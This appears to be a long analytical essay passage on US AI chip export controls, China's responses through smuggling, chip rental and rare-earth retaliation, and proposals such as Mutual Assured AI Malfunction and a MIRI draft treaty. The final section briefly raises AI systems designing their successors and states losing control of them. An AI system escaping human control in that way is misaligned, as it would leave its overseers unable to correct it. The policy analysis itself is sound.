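The remote-access rule may benefit American companies. Investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, many of them built for Chinese customers, and the owners must find other tenants. American AI companies are short of data centres and may get the chips in these ones at a discount. Operators with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop those customers. The rule also exempts purely commercial uses such as social media. This exemption will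 be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run commercial services and also build advanced AI models.

### What the controls cost

When the US government first restricted Nvidia's best chips in August 2022, Nvidia warned investors in a filing that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. The chipmaking-equipment companies Applied Materials and Lam Research each expected to lose up to about $2.5 billion of sales in 2023. After the H20 ban, Nvidia reported that it had written off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold chips, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the whole Chinese market for AI chips was worth $50 billion a year.

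| Measure | Loss | Share of a $30 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| First controls, three companies' estimates for a year | About $6.6 billion of sales | 0.02% |
| H20 ban, if the second quarter's loss had continued for a year | $32 billion of sales | 0.11% |
| The whole Chinese AI chip market, by Huang's estimate | $50 billion of sales a year | 0.17% |
| Chinese blockade of Taiwan, first year | | 3.3% |

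The first three rows overstate the country's loss. Part of the price of an Nvidia chip pays for manufacturing in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other customers instead. Its sales to China rose under the controls, from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, because it kept designing chips that the rules allowed. Its total revenue grew almost fivefold over the same period. Washington has never had to defend the controls while the chip industry was shrinking.

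The most careful study of American suppliers, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report, finds a larger number but measures something else. It covers 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its trade blacklists and related watch lists. Using records of who supplies whom, it compares American companies that had supplied a listed firm with similar companies that hadn't.

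In the twenty days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares lost about 2.5% relative to what the market would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. Over the next three years, they didn't replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. They also dropped Chinese customers who weren't on the list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on.

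The $130 billion equals about 0.4% of GDP, but it is a one-off fall in the value of companies' shares, not an annual loss of output. If investors value a company at 20 times its yearly profit, the fall equals about $6.5 billion of lost profit a year, or 0.02% of GDP. The study also covers all blacklisted Chinese entities, from telecoms companies to universities, and most of its sample predates the chip rules. So although it shows that controls hurt the companies whose technology they protect, it does not measure how much the chip rules cost.

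CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* argues that the real cost will come later, because lost revenue leaves American firms with less to spend on staying ahead. This hasn't visibly hurt Nvidia, whose revenue has grown quickly. It could matter more to smaller suppliers, although Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in affected firms' capital spending.

### What officials said about an AI lead

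Biden's officials came to hold something close to the dominance belief. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials grew concerned after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that human-level AI might come soon, might arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

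The timing fits the idea that belief in decisive AI stakes made the government more willing to accept costs. The first rules came a month before ChatGPT, and officials justified them mostly on military grounds. The most expensive measure, the global licence rule, came when the belief was strongest. But Biden's officials issued that rule a week before they left office, so its costs would have fallen on their successors.

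The Trump administration speaks of dominance just as often. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", and Trump has expressed the dominance belief himself. But also in July his government promised licences for the H20, and in December he allowed sales of a much better chip.

Some of his advisers meant something different by dominance. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning the race means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. On this view, the United States wins by having the largest market share, and an export ban reduces that share.

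### Why the same belief supports selling chips

Sacks and Nvidia argue that selling chips to China protects the American lead. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which will use the money to improve their chips. Chinese programmers will write software for those chips, and other countries may adopt them too. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

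A government that wants to hold China back therefore has to judge when the AI race will be settled. Suppose Chinese developers get 100 units of computing power every year with American chips. Without those chips, they get 60 in the first year, rising by 15 each year as Chinese chipmakers catch up.

| Years since the ban | Total computing power with American chips | Total without them |
|---|---|---|
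| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 300 | 225 |
| 6 | 600 | 585 |
| 7 | 700 | 735 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,275 |

The ban holds China back if AI will give someone a decisive lead within six years, while selling chips holds it back if the contest lasts longer. Officials who expect human-level AI soon should therefore favour the ban, and those who think it is distant can favour sales even if they care just as much about winning. Transformer also connects short timelines with chip controls.

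The example assumes that selling chips stops China from developing its own. If Chinese chipmakers improve equally fast either way, selling only adds to China's computing power and the ban is better at every date. Sacks's policy also works only if Beijing is willing to buy, and China's small orders of H200s suggest that it doesn't want to become dependent on US chips.

Selling chips to a Target could help enforce an AI agreement, because a Target that depends on American chips has something to lose from a later embargo. But it could also enter the dispute with hundreds of thousands of chips that an embargo can't remove. Renting chips to Chinese companies would keep them dependent without giving them a stockpile, though the November 2026 rule restricted this option.

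### Why governments go easy on their own firms

Beliefs about AI may not be needed to explain weak enforcement. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2014) presents a game-theoretic model of a state that imposes sanctions, then decides how strictly to enforce them against its own firms. Strict enforcement loses those firms business and helps their foreign competitors, so the state often has a reason to let violations pass.

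Whether sanctions succeed depends on the Sender's share of the Target's market. If the Sender's firm sells little there, sanctions hardly affect the Target. If the firm dominates the market, sanctions could do great damage, but the firm would lose so much that its government hesitates to enforce them. Sanctions are most likely to succeed when the share is moderate. The model also predicts that Senders tend to impose sanctions when the conditions for success are poor.

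A hypothetical example shows how AI Stakes could affect enforcement. Suppose the Target's market is worth 100 a year, sanctions work only if the Sender's firm has at least 30% of it, and the Sender's government values their effect at 50. The government enforces the sanctions only if the firm's share is between 30% and 50%. A firm with 90% would lose 90, so the government would not enforce them. If the government valued the effect at 100, it would enforce them against any firm with more than 30%.

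Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He had an interest in making the controls look harmful, but nobody doubts that Nvidia started with almost the whole market. Bapat and Kwon predict that a Sender in that starting position is most tempted to enforce controls loosely, and the eight officers fit that prediction. The remote-access rule fits too, because Washington acted against a major loophole when American companies could take over much of the lost business.

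Bapat and Kwon's model is worse at explaining why the Justice Department prosecutes American companies. In March 2026 the department charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. Prosecutors who find a false shipping document don't consider Nvidia's market share. The model also treats the Sender as a single government, but agencies in Washington wanted different things.

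In the example, strong enough belief in the Stakes solves the problem of weak enforcement. So a Sender that tolerates smuggling probably doesn't believe that each shipment brings its rival closer to permanent dominance, whatever its leaders say in speeches.

### Lobbying, trade talks or belief

If lobbying explains the US government's changes of course on chip controls, its decisions should favour Nvidia. If trade talks explain them, controls should loosen when relations with China improve. If officials believe that denying China chips preserves a vital lead, controls should tighten regardless of what Nvidia or Beijing wants.

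| Decision | Good for Nvidia? | Were relations with China improving? | Less computing power for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules | No | No | Yes |
| October 2023 rules | No | Yes, a month before a summit | Yes |
| January 2025 global rule | No | No | Yes |
| April 2025 H20 ban | No | No, during the tariff war | Yes |
| May 2025, global rule dropped | Yes | Yes, a tariff truce began that week | No |
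| July 2025, H20 ban reversed | Yes | Yes | No |
| December 2025, H200 allowed | Yes | Yes, after the October truce | No |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | No | Yes, in the week of a summit | Yes |

Belief in decisive AI stakes best explains why Biden's officials tightened the controls even when relations with China were improving and Nvidia objected. From April to December 2025, an explanation based on the trade talks fits every decision, and one based on lobbying fits all but the H20 ban. Lutnick's comment about magnets is direct evidence for the first explanation, at least for the H20.

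Lobbying probably had some influence. Huang had access to Trump, and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stricter controls. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Transformer, but that was under half a per cent of the $239 million raised, and other technology companies gave as much. Companies also lobbied on the other side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research groups that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy, and it is also Transformer's main funder.

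The November 2026 rule is the hardest to explain. The trade talks with China were a reason not to tighten controls, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. Nvidia's crisis may have removed an obstacle, and pressure from Congress was growing, but neither explains why the Treasury wrote the rule when its head, Bessent, was leading the talks. The simplest explanation is a change in belief about AI's stakes, though Bessent may have wanted something to bargain with, and no published document settles which it was.

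### How strong a test this is

The losses are too small to show what the United States would pay in a crisis. Washington accepted costs of about 0.02% of GDP in 2022 and 2023, and in July 2025 it gave up a ban that might have cost around 0.1%. Taken literally, these figures imply that it would accept less than a thirtieth of the cost of a Taiwan blockade to deny China AI chips. But the two decisions came from different administrations, and the one that ended the ban included people who thought selling chips was the better way to stay ahead. They would have ended the ban even if it had cost nothing, so for them, ending it wasn't a refusal to pay.

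It is still hard to believe that the government acted on the strongest form of the dominance belief. By the Cost tolerance formula, a government that valued a lasting AI lead at just one year's GDP, and thought chip controls raised its chance of keeping that lead by one percentage point, would pay up to 1% of GDP for them. This is about ten times the annual cost of the H20 ban. An official who supported ending the ban must have thought that the lead was worth less, that the ban barely raised the chance of keeping it, or that something else mattered more.

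The 25% fee also suggests that Trump didn't think he was selling China a decisive advantage. If Chinese companies had bought 900,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each, the US government would have earned about $5.6 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, and a government wouldn't sell a decisive advantage for that little. Trump may have thought that China would get comparable chips anyway or that the sales would keep it dependent on US chips.

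Washington faced higher costs only when China threatened to impose them. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and after China restricted rare-earth exports, Washington suspended the extension for a year. It kept its main chip controls, which were then costing it far less than a rare-earth shortage would have.

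## China's response: absorbing, replacing and retaliating

Washington never told China what would end the chip controls, so Beijing had no demand to accept or refuse. It absorbed part of the loss, paid for substitutes and, in 2025, retaliated against American industry. A government that thinks AI will decide its future would do all of this, but so would one that cares less about AI and has good ways around the controls. The size of China's losses helps distinguish these two cases.

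### What the controls cost China

Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and that the United States had about sixteen times as much computing power for training, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting. The research firm Bernstein estimated a smaller gap, putting China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

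China's models are closer to America's than its computing power suggests. Finke estimates a seven-month gap, which matches the average in a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The gap in that comparison never exceeded 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the recent gap at six and a half months and cites an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone.

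The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed new models since Washington restricted chip rentals in November 2026, and that the gap could reach nine months. The restriction is only weeks old, though, and American companies have also made their models harder to copy.

Chinese developers have complained for years about access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. 聯合新聞網 reports that he more recently told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones, but that factories couldn't make enough of them and wouldn't catch up with demand before 2029. His estimate of the gap may be optimistic, since he had a reason to sound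 confident in front of investors.

The financial loss to China looks small. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without the controls. If they spend $50 billion a year, Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market, the same computing power would otherwise cost about $31 billion. The extra $19 billion is about 0.1% of China's GDP, close to what a year of the H20 ban might have cost the United States. This excludes any losses from having weaker AI, which nobody has measured.

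### Replacing American chips

China began paying for its own chip industry long before the controls. The state's main chip investment fund, set up in 2014, has raised about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) in three rounds, half of it in 2024. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 a month by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網.

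Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but admitted that it couldn't meet demand.

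Analysts disagree about how much computing power this adds. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a much lower estimate by the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses intentionally generous assumptions, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives the most optimistic assessment of China's factories.

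| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Roughly 0.2 to 0.6 million H100-equivalents | 1–2% of US production |
| Epoch AI | 0.88 million H100-equivalents | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips, on generous assumptions | 4% of Nvidia's |
| SemiAnalysis | Logic dies for tens of millions of chips, if factories made nothing else | No comparison |

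The last row is consistent with the others because a logic die is only the part of a chip that calculates. A leading AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China can barely make. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

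TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to win nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. The Institute for Progress forecasts that about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027 will come from American-designed chips. These forecasts can both be right because the first covers only this year's sales inside China, while the second also includes older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

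### Ways around the controls

Smuggling has supplied a large part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces restricted chips through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and an importer that handled $4.6 billion worth.

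Enforcement can reduce this trade. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the US threatened to restrict chip shipments there. 80,000 Hours reports that China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

Chips rented abroad may matter more for China's most advanced models than their share of China's total computing power suggests. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that share at about a fifth, a little below the Institute for Progress's 24%. Because rented chips sit in the large clusters that developers need for training, ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

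ChinaTalk's model implies that the new rule will delay China by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every tenth of this rented computing power it stops. The six-month delay in its title would therefore require stopping roughly half. Even if the rule stopped all of it, China's computing power would still grow. The Institute for Progress had forecast 8.8 million H100-equivalents for 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented, and the remaining 6 million are 30% more than China has today.

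This year, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the limits. They copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models. Beijing denies that Chinese developers use it maliciously.

### Why Beijing turned down American chips

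Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, whereas a Target that thought AI would soon decide everything would presumably buy every chip it could. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised licences for the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden security flaws. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it.

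The H200 is a better test because it outperforms any Chinese chip, and the Institute for Progress didn't expect Huawei to match it before late 2027. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) predicted that Chinese cloud companies would buy it aggressively, but Beijing told them to hold off. Customs disputes and Washington's conditions on how buyers could use the chips also blocked deliveries, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, so Beijing's decision explains only some of the undelivered chips.

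Beijing may have given up a lot of computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the nearly 900,000 H200s that Washington had approved by May 2026 would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year, or a fifth of China's total.

Security fears explain part of China's reluctance to buy American chips. Members of the US Congress want chips to report their location, and the H200s must pass through the United States for testing. But ChinaTalk reports that in the same period ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. Chips there would be at least as exposed to American interference as chips in China. According to 聯合新聞網, regulators raised security concerns in public while privately ordering companies to stop buying.

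**Bargaining** is a good explanation for the first refusal, since Washington offered the stronger H200 five months later. It is a weaker explanation for the second, because China kept refusing the H200 too. In trade talks in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials reportedly asked for high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei build its own chips.

**Self-reliance** best explains why China refuses Nvidia chips at home but tolerates Chinese companies renting them abroad. An Nvidia chip sold in China takes an order away from Huawei, whereas one rented in Malaysia mostly doesn't. The policy gives Chinese chipmakers customers and still gives Chinese AI companies computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes the same conflict between the two industries' interests. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly told large AI companies that anyone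 who refused domestic chips was a traitor. He and other officials also took offence at Lutnick's remark about selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product.

China's refusal mirrors Sacks's argument for selling, since China accepts a shortage now to escape dependence later. This makes sense only if its government expects the contest to last.

### Rare earths: raising the Sender's costs

China first linked minerals to chips in 2023, when it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of both to the United States. In 2025 it moved to rare earths, and the two governments escalated in turn:

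| 2025 | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 April | Announces a further 34% tariff on Chinese goods | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| 12 May | Cuts its tariffs, by then 145%, to 30% | Cuts its own from 125% to 10% and promises to suspend its other countermeasures |
| Late May | Says licences are too slow and restricts chip-design software | Keeps issuing licences slowly |
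| June–July | Lifts the software restrictions and promises H20 licences | Approves more magnet exports |
| 29 September–9 October | Extends its blacklists to companies half-owned by listed firms | Adds five rare earths and claims control over some foreign-made goods containing them |
| 10 October | Threatens an extra 100% tariff | Keeps its new rules |
| 30 October | Suspends the ownership rule and halves one tariff | Suspends the October rules but keeps the April licences |

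The April licence requirement covered exports to every country, so it hurt Europe as well. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were 74% lower than a year earlier, and those to the United States were 93% lower. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week. European car-parts makers said that Beijing had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications and that several production lines had stopped.

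Nobody has published a reliable total for the damage, but the closure of one Ford plant illustrates China's leverage. The United States imports only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals a year. If the plant normally builds 4,000 vehicles a week at about $45,000 each, closing it for a week held back $180 million of output, although Ford could make up some of it later. China earns roughly $3 billion a year, or 0.015% of its GDP, from exporting magnets, so even a complete halt to those exports would have cost it little.

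In the earlier bargaining example, denial made sanctions worth 39.5 to a Sender, and they cost it 30. Retaliation that added 10 would raise the cost to 40, enough to stop the Sender from using them. Washington, however, gave up only the ownership rule.

China's leverage over rare-earth supply also weakens with use, as Russia's leverage over its neighbours did. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But China could do much more damage before new refineries open.

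Other Senders should expect similar treatment. Mertens argues in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* that Targets retaliate more often when they are economically stronger than the Sender. Support from an international organisation makes retaliation less likely, because it signals that more countries may join in and makes retaliation look less justified. The American controls had no such support, but sanctions for breaking an AI agreement might. That could reduce China's retaliation, though it is unlikely to prevent it entirely.

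### What Beijing believes about AI

Some American analysts think China's leaders hold something like the dominance belief. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the Communist Party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and is using every means to strengthen China's AI industry. China's 2017 AI plan calls AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Xi has called AI an "epoch-defining technology", according to a Spectator opinion column, *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026).

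Others think Beijing sees AI mainly as a tool for industry. Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that some Chinese companies talk about human-level AI but policymakers care more about efficient models, wide use and AI in the physical world. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but no date for human-level AI.

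*Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) argues that China's factories generate data that improves its industrial AI, and that efficient open models let this continue without the best hardware, which would make chips matter less. *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar argument by the Hong Kong scholar Li Cheng, who also counts energy among China's advantages. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

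The two views overlap, since a government can consider AI strategic because it transforms factories. Chan also attributes China's focus partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so official priorities may reflect what China can do more than what its leaders believe. China's refusal of the H200 offers some evidence of those beliefs. Turning down a fifth of the country's computing power would have been reckless if its leaders expected a decisive lead within two or three years, but not if they wanted an independent industry by 2035.

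Beijing's statements on slowing down don't settle what it believes about the stakes of AI. 80,000 Hours describes a common American argument that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI led to no limit on training. A government that held the catastrophe belief might have asked for such a limit. A government that held the dominance belief and feared losing might also have asked for one, unless it thought a halt would preserve the American lead.

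### Stakes or alternatives?

China has probably withstood the export controls so far mostly because it has had alternatives. Nearly half of its computing power in 2026 came from renting and smuggling, and Huawei's production relied on foreign memory. The controls cost China perhaps 0.1% of its GDP, while Iran lost about 9% before it accepted nuclear limits. Almost any government would tolerate a loss as small as China's, even if it cared little about AI.

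Retaliation also depended on alternatives. China could use its hold on rare earths to hurt American carmakers with little harm to itself. It imposed its April measures in response to a tariff on nearly all its exports, so they provide little evidence about AI. Rare-earth restrictions were the most popular response to chip controls in the Carter Center's survey, but no official document shows that public opinion drove the policy.

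Beijing discouraged domestic purchases of better chips even though this meant a real loss of computing power. High Stakes are needed to explain that choice, and they seem to have been independence from American suppliers. Beijing might therefore resist a demand to cap training less than a demand to keep buying from Nvidia, provided that the cap also bound the United States.

The coming year will test China's commitment to self-reliance harder than the last four did, because Huawei is using up its foreign memory, and both the grace period for foreign data centres and the trade truce end in early 2027. Large purchases of H200s would show that Beijing's earlier refusal depended on having other sources. If Beijing still refuses them and accepts a wider gap with American models, its Stakes in self-reliance are higher than the past four years could show.

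## When sanctions seem too weak or too slow: sabotage and preventive force

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive AI lead within months may conclude that no sanction can work in time. It could then accept defeat, join the race, or wreck the rival's project by hacking or bombing it. Several proposals for controlling AI rely on that last option, at least as a threat. If the threat is believable, it might also make governments more willing to bear the cost of sanctions, because losing 3% of GDP looks better when the alternative is war.

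### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, predicted that no major power would let a rival turn an AI lead into dominance. They expected each power to threaten to sabotage any project that endangered its survival, which would discourage the others from starting such projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

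*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that governments aim the threat at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that design their successors without human researchers. A government could fear this under either the dominance belief or the catastrophe belief, because the state that achieved it might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, or might lose control of what it had built. Loss of control would alarm even that state's allies.

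They also think sabotage is feasible. Leading models need data centres that are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have weak security. Powerful states could also block the supply of AI hardware for months or years through an embargo, which would be one of the milder steps. A government would start with small interventions to show its discomfort and move to more severe ones if the rival continued.

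Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack afterwards. MAIM would stop a project before it finished, so it is a form of denial that uses force instead of export controls.

### Draft treaties that end in force

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. The United States and China would lead it, and it would ban the largest training runs. Its penalties increase in steps:

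1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation isn't good enough, an Executive Council can order closer monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, members sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware.

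An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* describes the purpose as averting war by giving frightened governments other options to try first. MIRI would apply the same steps to states that never joined, and cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents.

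Sanctions may get little time to work under this draft. A member can skip the third step in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a training run that will finish in three months is surely time-sensitive. The Council also decides by unanimous consent, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, the two most important possible violators. Either could presumably block a finding against itself. But a member with credible evidence can use force before the Council reviews the case. The treaty therefore makes a joint call for sanctions against either country harder to obtain than permission to attack it.

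A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite the penalties.

Another proposal is for a coalition of middle powers, which can't win an AI race and don't want to depend on the winner. Its penalties would rise from export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. The members would agree in advance on the penalty for each violation and impose it together, which would spread the Target's retaliation among them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The GDP threshold is slightly more than China's share of world output but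 less than America's, which is about a quarter.

The proposal is built around very severe sanctions, but its supporters concede that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that expected total victory soon. They would therefore let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

One objection to MAIM is that nobody knows which act would trigger an attack. AI companies already use AI to help design better AI, so a rival would have to judge when that help had become full autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested, without giving an exact threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. That is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone.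 David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, also warned that recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most forecasts, and that inspections would allow governments to set an earlier limit if it proved faster.

Governments would also have to see what their rivals were building, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* emphasises. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, and low under an internationally agreed halt. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, governments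 could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that a state could reliably retaliate or even know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the sabotage itself removes the threat. Their reply addresses whether sabotage could slow a project, but not how the victim would respond. A government that believed its future depended on the project might retaliate by bombing its rivals' data centres or stopping rare earth exports.

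Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the objection most relevant to Stakes in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They argue that the threat of sabotage adds little reason to stop, because a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it.

Suppose a prohibited project costs 20 and yields a prize the Target values at 100 unless sabotage succeeds. If sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, the project's expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the Target goes ahead. Sabotage deters the Target only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, or more than about 93% if the Target values the prize at 300.

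Sabotage could make sanctions more effective, though. The table shows how large a loss sanctions would have to impose to stop the Target:

| Value of the prize to the Target | Sanctions alone | Sanctions plus a 70% chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 300 | 280 | 70 |

Higher Stakes still make the Target harder to stop, but a credible threat of sabotage greatly reduces the sanctions needed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a Target would have to spend money protecting itself even if nobody attacked, which would leave less for AI research.

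Other RAND researchers would rather make a rival's success less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival reaching AGI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. If these plans worked, a Sender would have lower Stakes and less reason to attack, but by the Cost tolerance formula it would also be less willing to pay for sanctions.

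### Why hidden programmes are the dangerous ones

Powell's explanation of preventive war, in which a rising state can't promise to stay restrained, takes the rise as given. Political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that a state usually chooses to rise quickly, for example by building nuclear weapons. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, summarises their argument:

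1. A weapons programme takes years to produce anything, so a stronger state that sees it can attack before it is finished.
2. The weaker state expects this and doesn't start.
3. If everyone could see every programme, there would be no programme to attack and no preventive war.
4. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty. Some states hide real programmes, and others can't prove that they have none.

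Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear programme that didn't exist. The political scientist David Lake objected that there was no uncertainty, because nearly everyone, including the whole Bush administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. But the theory can also apply to a government that is certain and wrong. Iraq's activities were hard to observe, so American officials had to rely on inference, and Iraq couldn't easily show them that they were mistaken.

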